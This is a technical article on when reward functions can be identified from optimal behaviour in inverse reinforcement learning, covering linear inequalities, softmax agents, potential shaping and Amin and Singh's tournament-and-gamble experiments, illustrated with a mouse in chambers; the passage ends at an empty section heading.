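# When a learner can shape the environment: conditions for identifying reward functions from optimal behaviour

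## What does it mean to identify a reward function from behaviour?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner watches an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) and tries to infer its reward function from its behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each situation according to how good it is for the agent, and the theory assumes that the agent acts to maximise it. Engineers use IRL to train robots and driving systems from demonstrations, and economists use a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, to infer the preferences of workers, customers and doctors. Both methods are limited because behaviour that is optimal under one reward function is usually optimal under many others. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner who can change the agent's surroundings can narrow down the reward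 function much further than one who only watches. How much further depends on what counts as identifying the reward function.

### A mouse in three chambers

A mouse is in a row of three connected chambers, A, B and C. The chambers are the states, and in each one the mouse has two actions, a step left and a step right. If it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is, which counts as arriving there again. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. Here they are all zero or one, but they would not be if a slippery floor made one step in ten fail. A discount factor γ, between zero and one, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The states, actions, dynamics and discount factor make up the environment. An environment plus a reward function is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of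 sequential choice under uncertainty. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose the mouse gets 1 for arriving in A, nothing for B and 2 for C, or (1, 0, 2) for short. A policy specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of rewards from there on, and an optimal policy maximises this value in every state. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that stays in A for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A mouse that walks from A to C gets nothing on the first step and 2 on every later one, for a discounted total of 18. The optimal policy is therefore to step right everywhere. A less patient mouse, with γ = 0.4, gets 1.67 from staying in A and 1.33 from walking, so its optimal policy in A is to stay.

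In general the value V(s) of a state and the value Q(s, a) of an action in that state satisfy the Bellman equations

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γ V(s′)],  V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and P gives the dynamics. Some papers attach the reward to a state and an action, or to the whole transition from s to s′, instead of to arrival in a state. That choice affects how much a learner can recover.

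### The inverse question

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the reverse problem for control engineering, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. Kalman solved it for a narrow class of systems, with linear dynamics, quadratic losses and a single control variable. Economists studied related questions in the 1970s. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, brought the problem into machine learning, partly to develop computational models of human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then sought to describe every reward function for which a given policy is optimal in a known environment.

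Ng and Russell, like Kalman, were asking for a set of answers. They called the existence of a large set "degeneracy" and handled it with a heuristic that picks a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by a wide margin. This heuristic returns a single reward function but gives no reason to think it is the agent's.

The policy is enough for imitation in an unchanged environment, but the reward is useful when the environment changes. If the door between B and C were shut, a mechanical mouse running the copied policy, "step right everywhere", would push against it forever and collect nothing. The real mouse would turn round and settle in A, and anyone who knew its rewards could have predicted this before the door closed. Ng and Russell accordingly called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Jordan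 Alexander's *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018). Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a different level of noise in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the same motive in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they contrast a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics of its training, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to dynamics the learner has never seen.

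Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument. People's decision rules are their best responses to their circumstances, so when a government changes the circumstances, the rules change too, and a model fitted to the old rules mispredicts. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, apply this to IRL. To make such predictions, a learner may need the specific reward that the agent faces, and not just some reward that matches the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark. It has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so there was hardly any past behaviour under other tax rates to study. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would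 do under other rates. From these forecasts, which depend on the inferred preferences being accurate, they concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

### How the agent chooses, and what the learner sees

Inferring a reward function from a policy requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Most results on identifiability assume one of two such models.

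The strict optimiser, the agent used by Ng and Russell and by Amin and Singh, always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Its behaviour reveals little about magnitudes, since a mouse that steps right from A shows only that stepping right is at least as good as staying. A small change in the reward typically has no effect on the agent's choice, but it makes the agent switch actions if it changes which action is best. If two people in the same observed situation act differently, the only explanation under this model is that their actions are tied for the highest Q-value.

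The entropy-regularised agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and its optimal policy has the "softmax" form

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions b and Q now includes the bonuses still to come. Better actions are more probable and none has probability zero. If one of two actions is better by 1 and λ is 1, the agent takes it about 73 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.1 it slips roughly once in 22,000 choices. As λ shrinks to zero the strict optimiser returns, and as λ grows the agent approaches a coin-tosser.

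Rawat and Rust say they see no clear economic reason why people would value randomness for its own sake. But the softmax formula can also be derived without a bonus for randomness. In this second model, the agent is a strict optimiser whose reward for each action includes a temporary random term that the agent knows and the observer does not. If these terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the observer sees exactly the softmax probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models imply the same policy and the same distribution of observed states and actions, so no record of behaviour could distinguish them.

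For the learner the softmax agent is far more informative. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

λ log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b),

so a learner who knows λ can read off by how much one action beats another, where the strict optimiser shows only which one wins. Results proved for one of these agents do not automatically hold for the other.

The models also differ in how easily a learner can find out the agent's policy. Amin and Singh distinguish policy observation, in which the learner sees what the agent would do in every state, from trajectory observation, in which the learner sees only a sequence of states and the actions taken there. A strictly optimising mouse released in B goes to C and stays there, so the learner never sees what it would do in A. An entropy-regularised agent eventually tries every action. Cao and colleagues note that, if every state is reachable from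 every other, counting actions over a long enough trajectory recovers the agent's whole policy, and the dynamics as well. Much of the theory can therefore treat the policy as known and address only what it implies about the reward. A short trajectory adds estimation error to whatever ambiguity remains.

### When two rewards count as the same

The consistent set is the set of all reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. For the mouse it is easy to write down. Let a, b and c be the rewards of the three chambers, with the doors open and γ = 0.9. Stepping right everywhere is optimal exactly when

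b ≤ c and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c.

The true reward (1, 0, 2) passes both tests, but so does (0, 1, 2), which gives value to B and none to A. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour when the row of chambers is open. Once the door between B and C is shut, a mouse with (1, 0, 2) leaves B for A, while a mouse with (0, 1, 2) stays in B. A learner who had settled on (0, 1, 2) would therefore have wrongly predicted that the mouse would stay in B, which is what the copied policy does.

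Rawat and Rust describe a purer case of the same failure for the softmax agent. With λ = 1, a learner can fit any observed policy perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. Every state then has a value of exactly zero, because the probabilities in each state sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero. An agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one state to another, so it would follow the old policy under any dynamics, and the learner has learned nothing beyond that policy.

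If the learner observes the agent in several environments, the rewards consistent with all the observations are those that lie in every consistent set. Each new environment can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. The intersection will always include every reward function that is behaviourally equivalent to the agent's own. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they give the same optimal policies in every environment on the same states, whatever the actions, the dynamics and the discount factor γ. Adding a constant k to every state's reward adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number scales every value by that number, so neither changes the order of the policies. In Amin and Singh's example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), obtained by subtracting 1 from each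 number and dividing by 3.

For rewards that depend only on the state, these are the only equivalences. Amin and Singh prove this by converting each reward to a canonical form. They subtract the lowest reward and divide by the gap between the highest and lowest, so the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. (A constant reward has no gap, and its canonical form is zero everywhere.) Two rewards are behaviourally equivalent if and only if their canonical forms are the same. The mouse's reward (1, 0, 2) becomes (1/2, 0, 1) and its rival (0, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1/2, 1), so the two are not behaviourally equivalent.

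A reward is identifiable up to a transformation when every reward consistent with the observations differs from the true one only by that transformation. For the strict optimiser, the reward can be identified at best up to a positive scale and a constant. The entropy-regularised agent's behaviour also depends on the scale, because doubling all its rewards while λ stays fixed makes it favour better actions more strongly. Cao and colleagues therefore aim to recover the reward up to a constant alone.

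Amin and Singh use equivalence to split the complaint that IRL is ill-posed into two problems. Representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove, covers the ambiguity of units and the fact that a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity between rewards that really differ, and it persists only because the environments observed so far do not distinguish them.

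Amin and Singh require the learner to output a reward equivalent to the true one whenever the true one is not constant, and allow any output when it is. They make this exception because a mouse with a constant reward is indifferent to everything, so it may behave exactly like a (1, 0, 2) mouse in every environment the learner sets up. To always recognise indifference, the learner would have to answer "constant" in that case, and it would then be wrong about the mouse that really has (1, 0, 2). An approximate version of the definition requires that the canonical forms differ by at most ε in any state. With this exception, the learner has to assume that the agent's reward is not constant, which Amin and Singh consider the usual situation in practice. The softmax agent needs no such exception, because when it is indifferent it picks all its actions equally often, and the learner can see that.

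Experimental unidentifiability is the kind a learner can reduce by changing the environment. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent in a grid maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may also have a smaller reward, so that the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit the agent's policy in this maze. Moving the walls shows that y does matter to the agent. In a further maze, the agent chooses y over x when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, which gives the learner a first measure of y's reward relative to x's.

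## Why does behaviour in a single environment usually leave the reward undetermined?

Each observed policy rules out some reward functions, and the rest can be described exactly for both kinds of agent. They are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities if the agent is a strict optimiser, and are given by a formula with one free number per state if it is entropy-regularised.

### Linear inequalities for the strict optimiser

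Suppose the learner knows the environment and sees the whole policy π. Let R be the list of rewards, one for arriving in each state. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, and P_π the matrix when it follows π. An agent that arrives in a state and then follows π for ever collects that state's reward, then γ times the expected reward of the next state, and so on. The totals, one for each state, are

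W = R + γP_π R + γ²P_π² R + … = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. An agent that takes action a once and follows π afterwards gets P_a W. By the Bellman equations, π is optimal exactly when no such one-step departure pays in any state. This gives Ng and Russell's condition from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a,

with one inequality for each state and each alternative action. Everything in front of R depends only on the environment and the policy, which the learner knows, so the inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for rewards that the agent gets for being in a state. The current reward is then the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison, and the same inequalities result.

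For the mouse that steps right everywhere with γ = 0.9, W is 10c in chamber C, b + 9c in B and a + 0.9b + 8.1c in A. Stepping right is at least as good as stepping left in A exactly when a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c, in B when a + 0.9b ≤ 1.9c, and in C when b ≤ c. The inequality for B follows from the other two, so only the two inequalities in the previous section are needed.

Each inequality divides the space of possible rewards with a plane through the origin and keeps one side. Amin and Singh point out that if the rewards also have an upper and a lower bound, those that satisfy every inequality form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Constant rewards always belong to this set, because they make W the same in every state, so every inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0.

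The polytope can be large. If each chamber's reward can be anything between 0 and 1, about 32 per cent of the possible rewards, by volume, make "step right everywhere" optimal. The share is slightly larger if the learner sees only a trajectory. Amin and Singh then count a reward as consistent if some optimal policy for it agrees with the observed actions in the states the agent visited. If a mouse starts in B, walks to C and stays there, every reward with a ≤ c and b ≤ c is consistent. The learner can tell that neither A nor B has a higher reward than C, but not how A compares with B.

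The inequalities also show how much room Amin and Singh's grid maze leaves for the square y, which the agent may cross on its shortest path to x. Suppose that only x and y can be rewarding and that y lies m steps from x. The tightest limit on y comes from the agent's choice when it stands on y itself. Waiting there for one step earns R(y) but delays x, and the agent moves on at once only if

R(y) ≤ γ^(m−1) R(x).

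With γ = 0.8 and four steps between the squares, the same paths are optimal if y is worth anything from nothing to just over half as much as x.

### One reward for every value function

The entropy-regularised agent's action probabilities also show how much better one action is than another, but not how much of that difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the state the action leads to. Cao and colleagues prove this for rewards f(s, a) that may depend on both the state and the action.

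The softmax formula, in logarithms, is λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state with the bonuses for randomness included. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward f(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Substituting this and solving for the reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s),

where T gives the transition probabilities and v stands for the value function. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues is that v can be any function of the state whatever. For each choice of v there is exactly one reward function that yields both the observed policy and v as its value function, and it is this f.

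The rearrangement shows that if the agent's value function is v, its reward must be f. We still need to show the converse, that an agent with reward f has value function v. Let g(s) be the gap between the agent's true value in state s and v(s), divided by λ. Substituting f into the equation for the value shows that exp g(s) is an average, over the agent's actions, of exp(γ × the expected gap at the next state). In the state with the largest gap, g_max, no term in this average exceeds exp(γ g_max), so g_max ≤ γ g_max. Since γ is below one, g_max cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest gap cannot be negative. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, and the policy that follows from f is the observed one.

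Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, which are the values of v. For the mouse in three chambers, the policy fixes three of the reward's six numbers and leaves three free. One of these is a harmless constant added to every reward, but the other two leave ambiguity about what the mouse wants.

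Suppose we shut the door between A and B and put an entropy-regularised mouse with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 in the part with B and C. The learner sees it step right 73 per cent of the time in both chambers. Many rewards would produce this policy. One is an income reward, which gives 1 for every step that ends in C. Another is an entry reward, which gives 10 for entering C, −10 for leaving it and 0 otherwise.

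| Chamber | Step | Probability | Income reward | Entry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | right, into C | 0.73 | 1 | 10 |
| B | left, stays in B | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| C | right, stays in C | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| C | left, into B | 0.27 | 0 | −10 |

In the formula, the income reward comes from v = 13.13 in both chambers, and the entry reward from v = 13.13 in B and 3.13 in C. They produce the same behaviour because, at γ = 0.9, an income of 1 per step for ever is worth exactly as much as a lump sum of 10. A less patient mouse would behave differently under the two rewards. With γ = 0.5, it would step right 73 per cent of the time under the income reward and 99.3 per cent of the time under the entry reward. But until something in the environment changes, a learner cannot determine from any amount of data whether the mouse with γ = 0.9 likes being in C or arriving there.

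Any two rewards in the family differ by a potential-shaping term, whose potential is the difference between their value functions. Setting v to zero makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy, which lets a learner fit any behaviour without learning anything from it. Cao and colleagues observe that maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used group of methods, in effect takes v to be constant. They interpret this as a tacit assumption that the agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only the immediate reward.

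### The same limit in economics, and in larger spaces

Economists had already reached this result. As Kang recounts, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two reward functions in a dynamic discrete choice model with the same dynamics and discount factor produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by such a state-dependent potential. Rust had discussed identification in these models in the 1990s. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues remark in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this work was not widely known among IRL researchers.

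Economists usually resolve this by fixing the reward of one action, the anchor action, in every state. In a model of when to replace a machine, for example, the modeller could use the known price of a new machine to fix the reward for replacing the old one. The anchor supplies n known numbers, as many as the policy leaves free. In each state, the formula for the anchor action becomes a linear equation in v. These n equations have exactly one solution, and v then gives all the other rewards.

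Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction because, whatever the softmax policy, some reward with the chosen anchor values fits it. But a wrong anchor gives a wrong reward, even though that reward fits behaviour in the observed environment. An analyst who set the reward for stepping left to zero in both chambers would recover the income reward, even if the mouse had the entry reward and lost 10 each time it left C. The analyst would then make a wrong forecast for a less patient mouse. An anchor helps with prediction in new conditions only if the modeller has independent grounds for it, such as the price of a machine.

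*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones. Its theorem covers an entropy-regularised agent with a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of decisions, whose reward may change from one decision to the next. Two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and by arbitrary changes on state-action pairs that the agent reaches with probability zero. For example, a mouse in a maze with a sealed room will behave the same whether the room holds food or an electric shock.

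Their result also shows how knowing the form of the reward can help. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled and food eaten. A change to the weights is undetectable from behaviour exactly when its effect on the reward amounts to shaping or to a change on unreached pairs. If the features allow no such change, the trajectories determine the weights completely.

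### When one environment is enough

Two kinds of prior knowledge about an entropy-regularised agent's reward can remove the ambiguity without a second environment. The learner may know that the agent faces a deadline and that its reward does not change as the deadline approaches, or it may know that the reward does not depend on the action.

Cao and colleagues show that a deadline alone does not determine the reward if the reward may vary over time, because the formula still contains an arbitrary value function for every moment before the end. If the reward stays the same, the agent's policy changes as the end approaches, and these changes give information about the reward. At the last decision, the action probabilities depend only on immediate rewards, because no reward follows. In the two-chamber example, a mouse with the income reward would step right 73 per cent of the time at its last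 decision, and one with the entry reward more than 99.99 per cent of the time. At the decision before that, the mouse also considers which chamber it will make its last move from, so its choices show how the chambers compare. Working backwards in this way can determine all the rewards relative to one another.

Kim and colleagues worked out when behaviour in a single environment with deterministic dynamics identifies the reward. From a fixed starting state, an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 follows each possible path with a probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. The relative frequency of two paths therefore gives the difference between their totals. The learner then finds the individual rewards by solving a system of linear equations, one for each path. In each equation, the coefficient of a reward is the number of times the path visits that state and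 action, with later visits discounted. The system determines the rewards up to a constant if the possible paths are varied enough.

Kim and colleagues' condition for enough variety is that after some number of steps, T₀, the agent could be at any state-action pair. A horizon of at least 2T₀ then guarantees identification. If the agent can get from every state-action pair to every other, the condition is also necessary, and it holds exactly when no whole number above one divides the length of every loop through the environment. In that case, a single place where the agent can stay put is sufficient, because staying put is a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's rewards to build a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

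A ring of four chambers in which the mouse must move at every step fails the test, because every loop has an even length. The mouse alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered chambers. Adding 1 to the reward of the odd chambers and subtracting 1/γ from that of the even ones changes the total discounted reward of every path from a given start by the same amount, so behaviour stays the same. The row of three chambers passes, because the mouse can push against an end wall and stay where it is.

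The reward is harder to identify when the dynamics are random. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state may have a reward 10 higher than the others, but the agent cannot influence how often it reaches that state, so it chooses all actions equally often, as it would if the reward were constant.

Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random dynamics with two conditions. Full access requires that, at some moment, the agent could be in any of the n states. Each sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted time spent in each state, and full action-rank requires n sequences whose lists are linearly independent. If both conditions hold and the learner knows any reward the agent gets for its final state, the policy determines the reward up to a constant. With full access but without full action-rank,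 the reward stays ambiguous. In Kim and colleagues' example, every sequence of actions gives the same list, so the rank is one. For the mouse that starts in A of the three-chamber row, three decisions are enough.

These results require more than a softmax policy. The agent must know when the run will end and plan for it, and its reward function must stay constant until then. The learner must also watch many short runs, because each run shows each moment only once. A mouse that does not know when the session will end behaves as if the horizon were infinite, so its behaviour does not provide the extra information.

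The other kind of knowledge concerns the form of the reward. If it depends only on the state, there are n unknown rewards instead of nk. All actions in a state then bring the same immediate reward, so any preference among them must come from the values of the states to which they lead. Each comparison of actions therefore reveals a difference in expected value between possible next states, and the question is whether these differences connect all the states. (A reward for arrival in a state counts too, since it is the same reward received one step sooner.)

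For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. In the row of three chambers, the mouse can go from A to A or B, and from B to A or C, so A is linked to both B and C. In the ring, every move from an odd chamber leads to an even one, and every move from an even chamber leads to an odd one. No odd chamber is therefore linked to an even one, and the adjustment described above again cannot be detected from behaviour. For random dynamics, the same test applies if, in each state, the agent has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

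Behaviour can rule out the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, but cannot confirm it. In the two-chamber example, the assumption implies that the mouse is equally likely to step right in B and in C. If it stepped right 73 per cent of the time in B but 60 per cent in C, no state-only reward would fit. The observed policy has 73 per cent in both, so it is consistent with the assumption, which then leads to the income reward. But a mouse with the entry reward would also step right equally often in both, even though its reward depends on the action.

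Adversarial IRL, a well-known method by Fu, Luo and Levine, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's transitions from those of an imitating policy, then splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang concludes that the split recovers the true reward only if four conditions all hold: the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the data cover a sufficiently connected environment, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

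For a strict optimiser, knowing that the reward depends only on the state or knowing the deadline is not enough to identify the reward. Ng and Russell's rewards already depended only on the state, and the mouse's true reward (1, 0, 2) still had the same optimal policy as (0, 1, 2). A deadline adds a set of inequalities for each remaining number of steps. But if the agent strictly prefers each action it takes, a small enough change to any reward changes none of these preferences. A finite number of such choices therefore leaves a whole region of possible rewards, which the learner can shrink only by presenting the agent with new choices.

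## How can a learner with full control over the dynamics recover the reward?

Amin and Singh imagine an "omnipotent experimenter", a learner who may impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions. They consider such power unrealistic, but it shows the most that experiments could achieve. For a strict optimiser whose reward depends only on the state, their algorithm recovers the reward to any desired accuracy, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. It first finds the best and worst states, then measures the reward of every other state relative to those two.

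The algorithm needs only two actions. If the agent has more, the learner gives each extra action the same effect as one of the first two.

### A tournament for the best and the worst state

To compare two states s and s′, the learner sets the dynamics so that in each of them one action keeps the agent where it is and a second action takes it to the other state. An agent that stays in s forever collects R(s)/(1 − γ), and one that moves to s′ and stays there collects R(s′)/(1 − γ). Moving back and forth is never better than settling in the state with the higher reward. So if the agent stays in s, the learner knows that R(s) ≥ R(s′), and if it leaves, that R(s) ≤ R(s′). This holds for any discount factor, so the learner does not need to know the agent's.

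Shutting the door between B and C in the row of chambers made A and B such a pair, which is why it let the learner tell the mouse with rewards (1, 0, 2) from the one with rewards (0, 1, 2).

The pairs do not affect one another, so with d states the learner can set up d/2 pairs in a single environment. It then pairs the winners in the next environment, as in a knockout tournament. Each round halves the number of candidates, so after about log₂ d rounds one state remains, which has the highest reward. A second tournament, in which the less attractive state of each pair advances, finds a state with the lowest reward.

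Amin and Singh run the two tournaments one after the other, but a learner could save time by combining them. The losers of the first round must include a worst state, so from the second round on, the learner can pair winners with winners and losers with losers in the same environment.

### A gamble in every other state

For the second stage, the learner makes the best and the worst state inescapable, so that both actions keep the agent there. In every other state s, one action keeps the agent in s. The other is a gamble, which leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. Staying in s for ever is worth R(s)/(1 − γ), and the gamble is worth [p R_max + (1 − p) R_min]/(1 − γ), where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. The factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels, so the agent takes the gamble only if

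p R_max + (1 − p) R_min ≥ R(s),

and stays only if the opposite inequality holds. The factor cancels because the two end states are inescapable, which makes the prize last as long as the alternative. If the agent could leave them again, the value of the gamble would also depend on γ and on where the agent could go next.

At exactly one value of p the agent is indifferent:

p* = (R(s) − R_min)/(R_max − R_min).

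The probability p* is the reward of s in Amin and Singh's canonical form. The learner finds p* by binary search, starting with p = 1/2. If the agent takes the gamble, p* is at most 1/2 and the learner tries 1/4 next. If the agent stays, p* is at least 1/2 and the learner tries 3/4. Each state has its own gamble with its own probability, so the learner can run the searches for all d − 2 states in the same environments.

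Suppose that four states have rewards (1, 2, 3, 4), with canonical form (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). In the first environment, the learner pairs the states worth 1 and 2, and the states worth 3 and 4. The agent settles in the states worth 2 and 4. In the second environment, the learner pairs those two states with each other, and the states worth 1 and 3 with each other. The agent's choices show that 4 is the best state and 1 the worst. The learner then begins the search for the state worth 2.

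| Probability p of the best state | Gamble's worth per step | Agent's choice | Remaining range for p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1.75 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3/8 | 2.125 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5/16 | 1.9375 | stay | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

After seven environments, the range is 0.328 to 0.336, which includes the true value of 1/3. The learner also uses these environments to narrow the range for the state worth 3. For that state, the agent turns down the first gamble because 2.5 is less than 3, and the search converges toward 2/3.

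Ties do not affect the result. For the mouse with (1, 0, 2), chamber A lies exactly halfway between the worst and the best, so at p = 1/2 the mouse may either stay or gamble. Either way, the remaining range still includes 1/2, and the later steps converge on it.

Amin and Singh prove that the estimate differs from the agent's canonical reward by at most ε in any state, where ε is the width of the final range. The estimate always contains a 0 and a 1, so it is wrong for an agent whose reward is constant. Their definition of identification allows only this exception. They also use the gamble to prove that different canonical forms are never behaviourally equivalent. If two rewards have the same best and worst states but place a third state at different positions, the learner can choose a p between those positions, and the agent with one reward will stay while the agent with the other will gamble.

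### The standard gamble

Decision theorists have long used this kind of gamble to measure preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Frank Ramsey suggested it in 1926, as did John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The encyclopedia's example is someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This order does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam. To find out, we offer the person a choice between Bangkok and a lottery for the other two cities. If the person is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for the reward in Amin and Singh's result.

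Health researchers call the method the standard gamble. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the conventional form, in which a person chooses either to live in some state of health for a given time or to take a gamble that restores perfect health with probability p and otherwise brings immediate death. The utility of the health state is the p at which the person is indifferent between the two. Amin and Singh use transitions to set up the same choice, replacing perfect health with their best state and death with their worst state.

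The health researchers ask people hypothetical questions, while an IRL learner only watches what the agent does. Experimenters have also measured animals' utilities by watching them choose. In *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, monkeys chose between a safe amount of juice and an even gamble between a smaller and a larger amount. The researchers gave the smallest amount a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1, so the safe amount a monkey valued as much as a gamble between the two had a utility of 1/2. They then used a gamble between nothing and that safe amount to find the amount with utility 1/4. The researchers varied the amounts of juice and kept the odds even, whereas Amin and Singh keep the state fixed and vary the odds. The monkeys did not switch cleanly between the options, so the researchers fitted a curve to how often the monkeys chose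 the safe amount.

A reward measured by gambles includes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the best chamber holds ten pellets a day, the worst none and a third four, and the mouse prefers the four pellets to an even gamble between ten and none. The learner will then place the third chamber above 1/2, although four is less than half of ten. This placement is correct under the theory, which defines the reward as the quantity whose expected discounted total the agent maximises. But the learner should not read the result as a measure of how many pellets the mouse gets or how much it enjoys them.

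### How many environments, and how many choices?

Take 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01. Each tournament needs 10 rounds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and seven halvings reduce the range from 1 to 1/128, which is less than 0.01. The total is 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 environments, or about 17 if the learner combines the tournaments. In general the algorithm needs about

2 log₂ d + log₂(1/ε)

environments. Amin and Singh write this as O(log(d/ε)), where the O means "up to a constant factor". Doubling the number of states adds only two environments, and halving the permitted error adds one.

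A learner that observes whole policies needs only 27 observations because the agent faces hundreds of choices at once in each environment. A tournament among 1,000 states involves 999 comparisons, so the two tournaments involve 1,998. The gambles add seven choices in each of 998 states, or 6,986, so the learner must observe roughly 9,000 choices in total. If it sees only trajectories, each run reveals just one choice, because the agent either stays where it starts or moves to a state where the learner finds out nothing new. An experimenter with a real mouse would have to release it about 9,000 times, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

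Experiments on people use similar numbers of steps. *Experience and rationality under risk* used a related method with amounts of money and needed seven halvings to find each of five points of indifference. Each participant answered 36 questions, including one repeated to check reliability. At that rate, a scale for 1,000 states would take thousands of answers from one person.

Could a cleverer learner manage with far fewer environments? We can find a lower limit by counting bits. With two actions, a policy is a list of d yes-or-no answers, so one experiment provides at most d bits. After m experiments there are at most 2^(dm) possible records, even if the learner chooses each environment in the light of earlier results. The learner gives one estimate for each record. Even if it already knew the best and the worst state, the other d − 2 rewards could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An estimate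 of one reward is accurate to within ε only if the true value lies in an interval of width 2ε around it. To be accurate for every possible reward function, the learner therefore needs at least (1/2ε)^(d−2) different estimates. It follows that 2^(dm) ≥ (1/2ε)^(d−2), or

m ≥ (1 − 2/d) log₂(1/2ε).

For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the right-hand side is 5.6, so any learner needs at least six environments. Amin and Singh's second stage needs seven, or six if the learner reports the midpoint of the final range. The number of environments must therefore grow with log(1/ε), as it does in their bound. The bit count does not show that the tournaments are necessary, since naming the best of 1,000 states takes only about ten bits and a single environment can provide a hundred times as many. But the tournaments add only the logarithm of the number of states, so eliminating them would reduce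 the number of environments modestly at most.

With k actions instead of two, each choice could provide up to log₂ k bits, and the lower limit would fall by a factor of log₂ k. Simply offering several gambles at once between the best and worst states would not help, because the agent would always prefer the one most likely to lead to the best state.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

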